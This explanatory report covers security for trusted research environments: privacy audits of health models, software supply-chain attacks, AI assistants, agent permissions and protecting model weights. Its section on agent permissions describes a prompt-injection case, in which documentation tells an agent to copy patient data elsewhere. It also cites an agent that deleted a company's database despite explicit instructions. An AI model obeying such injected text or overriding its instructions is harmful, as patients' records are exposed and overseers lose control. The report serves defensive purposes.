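With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, plus δ. An attacker who tested 100,000 members and 100,000 outsiders would wrongly flag about 100 outsiders and correctly flag at most about 272 members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, so it no longer limits the true positive rate. "Differentially private" therefore means little unless the developer also states ε.

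The developer must also state what counts as one record. If a hospital protects each visit with ε = 1, a patient with ten visits is protected only at ε = 10. The guarantee weakens in the same way for groups, and Preen and Smith point out that it protects poorly against conclusions about everyone in a subgroup.

To train a neural network this way, a developer limits how far each record can shift the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the total, which reduces accuracy. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google, whose 2016 method became standard, tested it on images of handwritten digits. Their network classified 98.3% of the images correctly without noise, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. At ε = 2 it made about three times as many errors as it did without noise. Later methods do better, and large datasets help because the same noise matters less when more people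 contribute. But noise that hides one person can also hide a pattern shared by only a few, so patients with rare diseases are likely to lose the most accuracy.

Preen and Smith also cite research that found problems in practical implementations and often got better results from ordinary measures against overfitting. Those measures may well stop today's attacks with less loss of accuracy, but they don't guarantee protection against attacks devised after the release, when the TRE can no longer recall the model.

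### Random markers in a health-record model

Large generative models are harder to test for memorisation. They treat a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, drugs and blood tests, and predict what comes next. If a model correctly predicts that a patient on insulin has diabetes, it has probably learned the general link between insulin and diabetes rather than memorised that patient's record.

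Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (November 2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used random markers to test whether a model had memorised individual patients. They took de-identified hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a widely used American research dataset, randomly assigned each patient a marker, A or B, and added it to the end of the patient's record. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on 228,508 of these records, then gave it each record without the marker and compared the probabilities it assigned to A and B. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the marker, so a model that recovers it better than chance must have retained something about that patient.

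They measured recovery on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Patients in the training data | Patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| At its most accurate on new patients | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| At the end of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfitted on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The overfitted model was a control, and its near-perfect recovery shows that the test detects strong memorisation. In the full model, memorisation was real but weak. The model gave the correct marker a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients, and gave the wrong marker a probability above 55% for 22,311. The difference is 3.6% of all the patients. It gave a marker a probability above 75% for only two patients, and was wrong about one of them. An attacker could not have relied on the model's answer for any individual.

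Stibbe and colleagues also trained a matching model without markers and tried to extract medical facts from it. They gave it part of the records of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 others, and asked it to predict the next 100 events. When given a long history, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for the training patients. In another test, they took patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data. The model predicted depression about as often for patients it had never seen as for those it was trained on.

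These results are reassuring for this model, but the markers are a limited test. A marker carries one bit of information and comes after the whole record, so recovering one is very different from learning a patient's diagnosis from a few known facts. The model trained with markers was a separate one, although it performed almost as well on medical tasks as the one without them. The depression test could have missed some memorised diagnoses, because the prompts were short and many patients' diagnoses came much later in the record. Training stopped after four days, so a larger model or a longer run might memorise more.

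Even so, markers are practical in cases where LiRA would take too long. Training 100 shadow models at four days each would take 400 days on the same equipment, while markers require only one additional model. An institute that planned ahead could include the markers when training the model it intended to use, and would then not need the additional model.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested another model trained on MIMIC-IV, but did not use markers. Its six tests cover the prediction of whole histories, the disclosure of sensitive diagnoses, the information in the model's internal summaries of patients, membership inference, the effect of altering personal details, and leaks about rare or elderly patients. The model revealed no sensitive diagnoses when given only a patient's age, but it predicted them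 better when given more of the record. Membership inference did not clearly work.

The successful predictions were hard to interpret. When the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, it was plausibly making a sound medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, which looked more suspicious. Tonekaboni and colleagues investigated such cases by changing the patient's age. If a small change made the prediction disappear, they would treat that as a sign of memorisation. In the examples they describe, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. But risks vary with age, so this test can't establish whether the model memorised a patient's data as conclusively as a random marker can.

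Tonekaboni and colleagues' main tests work on a finished model, and they examine individual patients and the rare cases where a leak would do most harm. An institute that trains its own model should use both markers and these tests, but one that receives a finished model can't add markers, so it has to rely on tests like these.

### Foresight: a model that never left

All these tests measure what a model reveals after training. They don't cover permission to use the training data. Foresight, a model for predicting patients' future health, faced questions about whether its developers were allowed to train it on family doctors' records.

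Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, an AI model, inside NHS England's secure data environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including hospital admissions and vaccinations. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers built on Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the data or the model. The trained model had to stay in the environment along with the data.

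Family doctors' organisations objected in 2025. GP surgeries had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19, and the doctors' joint IT committee said it hadn't known the records were being used to train an AI model. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England defended its safeguards and said a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement, but it agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer investigated.

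*The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, quotes the researchers' August 2026 preprint on how far they had got. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure how well it predicted outcomes related to Covid-19. They had not yet asked to export even those summary results when NHS England paused their access. NHS England therefore had no published measurements to support its claim that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

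According to medConfidential, the Information Commissioner found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was Covid research. The group disputes that view, and the Commissioner's report doesn't seem to be public. The group also says a new legal direction in 2026 allows wider reuse of the GP records. But the project was still paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint.

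Nobody has reported a leak from Foresight, and keeping the model inside the environment seems to have worked as a security measure. But it couldn't address the doctors' complaint, which was about the purpose of the training. An institute can avoid such a dispute only by settling the permission before training starts, in terms that explicitly mention AI models. After training, it can delete a disputed table from the environment, but it would normally have to retrain the model to remove the table's influence from the weights.

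### Four ways to handle a trained model

An institute with a useful model has four main options:

| Option | What outsiders get | What may still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | A copy to run, study and adapt | Anything a present or future attack can extract | The institute can't recall the model |
| Release a model trained with noise | The same, but less accurate | A limited amount about each person | Accuracy, especially for rare conditions |
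| Allow queries only | Predictions | Whatever attackers can infer from the predictions | Running and monitoring a service |
| Keep the model inside | Checked results about the model | Little beyond those results | Few people can use or test it |

Ordinary release is reasonable for a simple model fitted to data from many people. A model with two weights fitted to 3,000 patients, for example, can't retain much about any one of them. A generative model with more weights than patients needs stronger evidence before release. The release agreement should state who is responsible if someone later extracts personal data, because Jefferson and colleagues warn that responsibility under data protection law may be unclear once the model has left the TRE.

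Release with noise is the best choice when a model must be public and the training dataset is large enough to keep the loss of accuracy acceptable. The institute has to choose this option before training, because adding a little noise to the finished weights doesn't automatically provide the privacy guarantee.

Query access keeps the weights on the institute's machines, which also makes them harder to steal, but it protects simple models poorly. Suppose an outsider queries the simple hospital-stay model, days = w × age + b. It predicts 5 days for a patient aged 40 and 7 days for one aged 60. Subtracting gives 20w = 2, so w = 0.1 and b = 1, and the outsider has the whole model after two queries. Nobody could solve for the weights of a large model this easily, but an attacker could still use its answers to train an imitation or to test whether a particular record was in the training data. To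 make these attacks harder, the institute can require logins, limit the number of queries and withhold confidence scores. It can also shut the service down if someone discovers a new attack, which it can't do once it has released the weights.

medConfidential argues for keeping the model inside. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group proposes that researchers test models within the TRE and take out only new medical knowledge, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Checkers can read a finding like that, and other scientists can challenge it. This is a good rule for research that aims to explain something. It doesn't work for a tool that has to estimate the risk for a particular patient in a hospital tomorrow, because the hospital needs the model's prediction. For large models trained on patients' records, query access for approved hospitals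 is probably the best compromise, provided that the institute has tested the model and can afford to run the service.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health restricted what researchers can do with generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data. They may not share the models outside their approved project or keep them after the project ends. The rule is easy to apply because it depends on the type of model and the source of the data, so a university can follow it without running simulated attacks. However, it places the same restrictions on a model that has memorised almost nothing as on one that can reproduce a patient's genome.

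## Bringing in outside software, models and AI assistants

Almost no team writes all its own software, so teams have to bring some in before they can train a model in a secure environment. A typical training script starts by loading packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for anyone to use. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies. In an example from Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists*, a researcher who wants three packages for R, a statistical language, has to install eight. A full set of AI tools can require hundreds, and an institute with many projects may need thousands.

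Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where people create 700 to 800 new projects a day. A package runs with the permissions of the researcher who installs it. Hostile code in a package can therefore read every patient record that the researcher can read, alter the records, or try to send them out.

### No internet, mirrors and allowlists

A TRE's isolated network stops a hostile package from sending data out, but the package can still corrupt data or results. The isolation also prevents researchers from installing software with one command.

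Many institutes let researchers install packages from a mirror, an internal copy of the public package collection. Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design* describes a mirror made of two servers. The external server downloads packages from the internet and pushes them to the internal one, and network rules block all incoming connections to the external server. The internal server accepts the packages and provides them to researchers, but it can't open a connection to anything. This lets packages in without letting data out, even if an intruder takes over the internal server. The first full copy of PyPI can take two weeks, and newly approved packages become available only after the next update.

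A package proxy is quicker to set up, because it fetches each package when a researcher asks for it. It needs an internet connection that reaches only the public download addresses, which don't accept uploads. An intruder who took over the proxy could install unapproved packages, but would also have to break into the public collection to get data out.

A complete mirror also copies malicious packages. At Tier 3, the Turing's level for most personal data, staff therefore block every package that isn't on an allowlist. This prevents a researcher who mistypes a package's name from installing a malicious one with a similar name. Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy* also mentions that a researcher could publish a second dataset on PyPI as a "package", install it inside the environment and match it against the patients' records, because anyone can upload any data to PyPI without review.

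Allowlists slow researchers down. Someone who needs an unlisted package has to explain what it is for, which alternatives exist and what risks it brings, then wait for a reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the administrators of each environment still decide whether to adopt the new list. If the list omits a dependency, the installation fails.

Arenas and colleagues suggest choosing packages for the list by properties that are easy to check, such as the number of users and developers, whether the source code is available, and how often it changes. These criteria keep out obscure fake packages but don't help when someone hijacks a popular one.

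### The LiteLLM attack, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface, so its users are mostly AI developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI. The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and sensitive files, and sent them to a remote server.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a user first reported the problem after 79 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the attackers uploaded it. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or 258,000 in that time, so nearly half of installations must have taken the newest version automatically. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

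An institute that waited three days before accepting any new version would have avoided the attack. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten similar attacks examined by William Woodruff, an advocate of such delays, had a window of less than a week. But a delay also holds back security fixes, and Arenas and colleagues point out that researchers often want new features early. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes, so staff can let those through immediately.

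*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait before installing a new release depend on someone else to install the bad version first. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since 13 users reported the package. However, security companies also scan new releases, so some bad versions can be caught before they harm anyone. An institute that holds patient records has a good reason to let others install new releases first.

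Scanners compare packages with lists of known flaws, and some also look for suspicious code. They are good at finding old packages that need updates, but a new attack may not be on any list for hours. Attackers can also get in through the scanner itself. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the attackers got the maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases. The US Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for research teams, still includes Trivy among its suggested scanning tools. Institutes need scanners but should not give them access to any password that can be used to publish or change software.

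Checksums and signatures help protect against substituted packages. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package in a project, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A LiteLLM user with a lock file from the week before the attack would have kept the clean version. Lock files also make research easier to repeat, though someone has to update them deliberately. PyPI can add a signed record of how the developers published a release, which makes it easier to notice a release that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password. LiteLLM adopted these records after the attack. A signature identifies where a package came from, but the code may still be harmful if an attacker controls the developers' release process.

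### Model files that run code

Opening a ready-made model can be as risky as installing a package, depending on the file format. Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, such as "make a list and put these numbers in it", and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file. The instructions can also call functions that run system commands, so an attacker can add a command that copies or deletes a folder. The model may still load and work normally, so the researcher notices nothing.

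The safetensors format stores numbers without instructions. A file starts with an index that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each group of weights, and the weights follow. For the hospital-stay model from earlier, the index would list w and b, and the numbers 0.1 and 1 would come after it. The loading program only has to copy the weights into memory. The Department of Energy recommends using such formats and checking each file's checksum or signature. Switching takes little effort, but converting an old pickle file requires opening it, which staff should do on an isolated machine with no sensitive data.

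A safe format doesn't protect a researcher who runs a script that comes with the weights. On 7 May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The real Privacy Filter removes personal details from text before someone sends it to an outside service. The fake copy had almost the same description but included instructions to run a loading script. The script displayed made-up training results while it downloaded a program that stole passwords and login keys from Windows computers.

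HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the figure almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that "liked" the model had names that looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. The bait would have appealed most to people trying to protect confidential text.

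A TRE can avoid this kind of attack by accepting only the weights and loading them with software it has already approved. Someone could still have poisoned the model during training, as with the chest-scan model that labels any image with a grey square as healthy. Neither a safe file format nor a malware scan will reveal that. The institute can only choose a developer it trusts and test the model on its own cases.

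### What a prompt takes with it

Most AI assistants run on a company's servers, so using one means sending text out. Researchers may think of the prompt as the question they typed, but the software often adds much more. Smith, Roff and Brown, in *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, compare four arrangements:

| Assistant | What normally reaches the provider | Access to files and commands |
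|---|---|---|
| Chat in a browser | What the researcher pastes or uploads | None |
| Autocomplete in a code editor | Code and comments from open files | Open files only |
| Agent on an outside service | Project files, commands and the conversation | Reads files and runs commands, with permission |
| Model on a local machine | Usually nothing | Depends on the tools it has |

Smith and colleagues think accidental transmission is the main threat for most researchers. An error message can include a patient's code, and a file path can name a disease and a hospital. A statistical model fitted in R may keep a copy of the data used to fit it, so an agent can find the records there even after the researcher removes the original table. Some R packages connect to an assistant every time R starts, because of a line in a settings file that the researcher may have forgotten.

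The provider may also keep prompts in its logs. An assistant with a memory can store details from one conversation and add them to later prompts. A diagnosis that a researcher pasted in March could then appear in a prompt about a different project in June.

The Department of Energy tells teams not to connect data or tools to an AI system until they can answer nine questions, which in short are:

1. What data will the system receive, who owns it, and what uses have they approved?
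2. Has the institution approved this exact service for that data?
3. What can the system see, including files, logs and stored memory?
4. What can it change, run or send?
5. Does it combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out?
6. What scientific mistakes could it cause?
7. Which actions need a person's approval?
8. How will the team stop it and undo its work?
9. Whom will the team call if something goes wrong?

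### One bug under three arrangements

Suppose a researcher in a TRE joins a table of 10,000 patients to a table of hospital discharge summaries. She expects one summary per patient but gets 10,400 rows, because 400 patients have both an original summary and a corrected one. She doesn't yet know that she needs to keep the corrected version.

If the TRE bans assistants, it doesn't permit any of the data to reach an AI company. NBER, an American economic research organisation, bans them in its "Aging" environment because of its data agreements. The researcher may then spend an afternoon on the bug. She could also follow Smith and colleagues' advice to develop the code with an assistant on another computer, using synthetic data, and then run it on the real data without one. That probably wouldn't reveal her bug, because her synthetic table will have one summary per patient unless she already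 suspects duplicates. She might also be tempted to breach the ban by retyping a row into a chatbot on her phone, which would take a few seconds.

An institute can use a contract to limit what an AI company stores and whether it trains on the prompts. *Secure AI In Research* (2026), from Teachers College, Columbia University's education school, requires a signed agreement and a security review for de-identified data about people. For health records covered by US privacy law, the researcher needs explicit approval from the security team and the sponsor. Staff demand can push institutes towards contracts. WestEd, an American education research agency, put AI services behind an isolated virtual desktop after staff repeatedly asked for unvetted tools, according to its *Building a Secure Generative Artificial Intelligence Environment for Research Use* (2024). One employee had tried a note-taking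 tool for a single meeting and then found it in all her meetings, with access to her calendar and email.

With a contracted service, the researcher could show a powerful model the actual rows and would probably find the duplicates in minutes. But the patients' codes and diagnoses would leave the TRE, as they do under a data download contract. The TRE would also have to open a connection to the provider, which a hostile package might use, for example, to send records to an account the attacker holds with the same company. Question 2 is the hardest here because the hospital that supplied the records has to agree. NBER prohibits putting restricted data into AI tools unless the data provider explicitly permits it.

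The TRE could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the data never leaves the TRE. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested eight such models on 20 data-preparation tasks from Next Steps, a British study that has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already done these tasks, writing thousands of lines of code. The team from University College London and Bristol reports in an article for DARE UK that the strongest models completed the tasks up to 87.9% of the time.

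Smaller models made more "silent" errors, in which the code runs but gives a wrong result. For example, a model might fix the researcher's bug by keeping the first summary for each patient. She would get exactly 10,000 rows, but 400 of them would be out of date. Whichever model she uses, she has to check which rows the code removed as well as how many remain.

The main obstacle is hardware, because the most powerful open-weight models need machines that few researchers have. TREs are better able than individual researchers to provide them. In a survey with 62 responses, DARE UK (2025) found that 70% of UK environments offered graphics processors or other AI computing, up from less than half in 2023. If several projects share one model, staff must keep each project's prompts and logs separate, or patient data could pass from one project to another.

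For patient records, a model inside the TRE is usually the best of the three because it helps the researcher work with the real data and removes much of the temptation to break the rules. A contracted service makes more sense for less sensitive work, where a stronger model may be worth the extra exposure.

### Why an agent needs tighter permissions than a person

The researcher might prefer an agent that opens the tables, runs the code and keeps trying until the join works. The Department of Energy recommends giving such an agent least privilege, starting with read-only access, rather than the researcher's own access to every record in her project.

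A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide an instruction in a package's documentation to copy the data folder to a certain address as part of the installation. An agent that reads this may copy the folder. People fall for tricks too, but a researcher would probably wonder why an installation needed her patients' records. The same instruction can also work on every agent that reads it.

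The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out, the combination in question 5. The Department of Energy advises teams to remove one of the three, or to put a person or an enforced control between them. A TRE's isolation removes the usual route for sending data out. But the agent must not be able to approve exports, because it could then send data out through the airlock.

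The limits also have to be outside the model. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's main database despite explicit instructions. A prompt that forbids deletion can fail in this way, but an operating system can refuse the command regardless of what the model does. For the discharge summaries, staff could give the agent its own login, read-only copies of the two tables, one folder for code, a time limit and no network access. If something went wrong, they could disable that login without affecting the researcher's account.

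Human approval helps only if people read the requests. Smith and colleagues show an agent asking to add a data file to a project's version history, where the user can also allow all such actions in every project from then on. A tired researcher could choose that option to stop the interruptions. The Department of Energy therefore suggests tightening permissions until few actions need approval, even though the agent can then do less on its own.

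### What TREs permit in 2026

Policies differ widely, and at least one has become stricter. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a TRE for data from long-running population studies. In December 2025, it let researchers apply to bring in ready-made models but not to take any model out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned model imports as well, including partly trained models and weights (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers can still use AI methods inside the TRE, but adding them to an approved project requires ethical approval and a new application.

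UK LLC has looser rules for packages than for models. According to its *The Trusted Research Environment (TRE)*, all approved users can install R packages from CRAN, the main public collection. The risk of hostile code alone doesn't easily justify this difference, because a package can run commands, unlike a safetensors model file. UK LLC also has to consider disclosure, unfair results and what study participants would accept, and it expects to loosen its policy on models. One of its staff co-wrote the DARE UK article that encourages TREs to offer local models.

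The Coleridge Initiative, an American organisation that runs a secure facility for government data, chooses and tests the AI tools itself. Its *AI with Purpose* (2025) describes an assistant that sorts and scores researchers' export requests inside an environment with no outside connection. It also sets out plans for another that would summarise material and translate code. Each tool goes through an outside review first. Researchers get less choice, but staff have to vet only a few models instead of a new set of weights for every project.

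## Protecting model weights

A TRE that brings in a public model can download it again if something goes wrong, but an institute that trained its own model, or received one in confidence, can't undo a theft of the weights. A large model's weight files hold the result of the whole training run, which draws on the data, the computing time and the researchers' methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost, and RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

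Model weights are hard to lock away because every machine that runs the model needs them in memory, usually unencrypted, and a large model runs on many machines at once. Training programs also save copies every few hours so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and researchers make more for experiments. The institute has to protect all of these copies, since a thief needs only one.

The large size of weight files helps an institute protect them. A training technique can be short enough to remember, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some techniques could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Nobody can memorise the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, so a thief has to move them over a network or on a storage device, and an institute can restrict both.

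RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023, after Meta had given it to researchers who applied for access. The French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases the weights apparently got out through people who had received them legitimately, which is how research institutes usually receive other organisations' models.

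### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
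|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Encryption, access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests, security staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
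| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

A layer of defence is independent if it would still protect the weights after every other layer failed. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a better firewall won't stop a bribed administrator. Culnane and colleagues objected to trading off the Five Safes against one another for the same reason.

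RAND's security levels cover only theft, not tampering or disruption, and RAND describes its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a standard. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Most certificates that institutes hold cover only part of a RAND security level. SP 800-171, which the NIH requires for genomic data, is just one item on RAND's list for SL3. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise found that the common data centre standards weren't designed for AI training.

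Since 2024, several groups have tried to turn the levels into something an organisation can build. NIST (2026) scheduled two talks for a July workshop on AI data centres, one on a RAND standard for SL3 and the other on a set of controls for SL5. The SL5 work comes from a task force that includes security staff from AI companies and data centres. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it starts with buildings and chips because those take years to plan. Unlike RAND's original levels, it also aims to protect integrity and availability.

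### Fewer copies and fewer readers

The cheapest measure is to delete copies that nobody needs. At SL2, weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, even at AI companies developers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines. At SL3, the organisation stores the weights in a few central places, and anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

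RAND also suggests that, at SL3, at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them with a limit on the output. Some of its experts wanted far fewer, in the low tens overall, and others thought a large reduction unnecessary or impossible. A university group might have fewer than 20 members and easily stay within these numbers. But on an ordinary cluster the system administrators can also read every file, and they seldom appear on a project's list of members.

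Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk if the key isn't stored with the disk. It does much less against an intruder on a running machine, because the weights must be decrypted for the model to run.

SL3 stops even authorised researchers from reading the weights directly. One option is to let them call only functions that the security team has reviewed. Reviewing these functions is difficult. A function that returns one weight looks harmless, but someone can call it 70 billion times. Letting a researcher choose the formula that scores the model's errors can also reveal the weights, one calculation at a time. Another option is to let researchers run any code on a machine with a very slow outgoing connection. The most flexible option is a computer with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

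These rules hinder an institute more than they hinder a company that sells access to a chatbot. The company's customers need only the model's answers, but a scientist studying why the model gave an answer has to examine its internal calculations. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research breaks the SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights.

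Monitoring should catch some of what the other measures miss. RAND recommends recording every access to the weights in a log that nobody can edit, and raising an alert when traffic rises sharply or a connection stays open unusually long. It also suggests planting a fake weight file on a server that no employee uses, so that anyone who opens it triggers an alarm. Many of its experts doubted that such decoys work.

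### How long a theft takes

An institute can make theft slow as well as difficult. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB = 1.12 trillion bits

Dividing the model's size by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the time needed to copy it. The last column applies to a compressed copy with four bits per weight, which often works nearly as well as the original.

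| Outgoing connection | Full copy (140 GB) | Compressed copy (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 130 days | 32 days |

RIKEN stopped Fugaku no more than about four days after intruders first used its status page as a foothold. In four days, a thief could have copied a 140 GB file of model weights and started on another model at 10 megabits a second, but would have copied only about 3% of the file at 100 kilobits a second.

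Incoming traffic can stay fast, so researchers can still load data and software quickly. An outgoing connection of 100 kilobits a second carries about 2,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a small group using a chatbot but much too slow for some research. A model of this size might have 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers for every token. Exporting all of those numbers at two bytes each would take nearly two minutes per token, or more than a day for a document of 1,000 tokens. Researchers would have to do the analysis inside the secure environment and export only the results.

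The table overstates how hard the theft would be. It assumes one thief with one connection, and a second connection would halve the time. A thief may also need only part of the model, because many large models consist of sections that work partly independently. RAND therefore advises setting the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. For this model that means 14 GB, which would take 13 days to copy at 100 kilobits a second. The calculation also does not cover anyone who walks out with a disk, finds a forgotten copy on another server, or uses the model's answers to train an imitation.

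RAND's example limits are far stricter than 100 kilobits a second. At SL4, the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, and the hardware has to enforce this, for example through a cable that can't carry more. For the 140 GB model, 5% is 7 GB a year, or about 1,800 bits a second, which is less than a fiftieth of 100 kilobits a second.

The limits also work best for the largest models. RAND suggests that up to 50 approved accounts could each export 1 GB a month, which looks safe for a model of several terabytes. If intruders controlled all 50, they could take the 35 GB compressed copy in about three weeks. Many institutes work with models much smaller than this one. A compressed model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB and would get through a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in just over three days. Thiergart and colleagues state that such limits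 depend on the model being much larger than the results that have to leave, and they require other controls when it isn't.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view fits an institute probably depends on what it exports. A team that asks a large model questions and saves the text will hardly notice the limit, but one that regularly moves whole models between machines would have to carry them on encrypted disks.

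### Confidential computing and attestation

Unlike narrow connections, confidential computing at least partly protects weights from the people who run the machine. It shields data and models while they are in use by keeping them in a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the processor.

The owner of the weights first has to know that the protected area is real and runs the right software. Attestation provides signed evidence of this from the hardware. A typical exchange goes like this:

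1. The processor loads a program into the protected area and calculates the program's checksum.
2. The protected area generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the checksum and the public key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The owner checks the signature and compares the checksum with the program it approved.
5. If both are right, the owner encrypts the weights so that only the private key can unlock them, and sends them.

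The owner of the weights checks the program's checksum before sending them. If someone has altered the program, its checksum will have changed and the owner doesn't send the weights. Otherwise, the program receives the weights and can run the model, while the machine's administrators see only encrypted data.

Large models run on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected region of the graphics processor's memory that hardware firewalls isolate from the rest of the machine. The main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the graphics processor, which decrypts them only after its own secure components have checked the environment. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of arrangement, in which the graphics processor has its own protection, from one in which only the main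 processor has protection and must extend it to the graphics processor.

Confidential computing could suit research partnerships well. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, points out that the technology can protect both a user's data and the model. For example, a hospital could use a national supercomputer to run a company's model on patients' scans. The company wouldn't see the scans, the hospital wouldn't see the weights, and the supercomputer's operators would see neither. The model's answers would still need an output check.

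In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technology but didn't consider it ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. For example, protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the main processor, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. A thief might also extract the weights by combining several approved operations, even if each is harmless alone.

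Attestation shows that a machine is running a particular program, but it can't show that the program is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that exposes the weights, they can still leak even though every check succeeds. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited code and to output only the model's answers. Researchers who change their code often would need a new audit each time, so confidential computing is better suited to running a finished model than to developing one.

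### What different institutes can reach

Institutes rarely publish a security level, but RAND's lists allow a rough estimate.

A university cluster can reach SL1 if somebody maintains it, and modern equipment or a cloud service provides much of what is needed. SL2 is harder because weights may not be stored as ordinary files in ordinary folders, which is how researchers keep them on most clusters. Servers also need security updates within 21 days, which Lengau could hardly have managed with parts that its vendors no longer fully supported. A university could probably bring a separate group of machines up to SL2 without changing the whole cluster.

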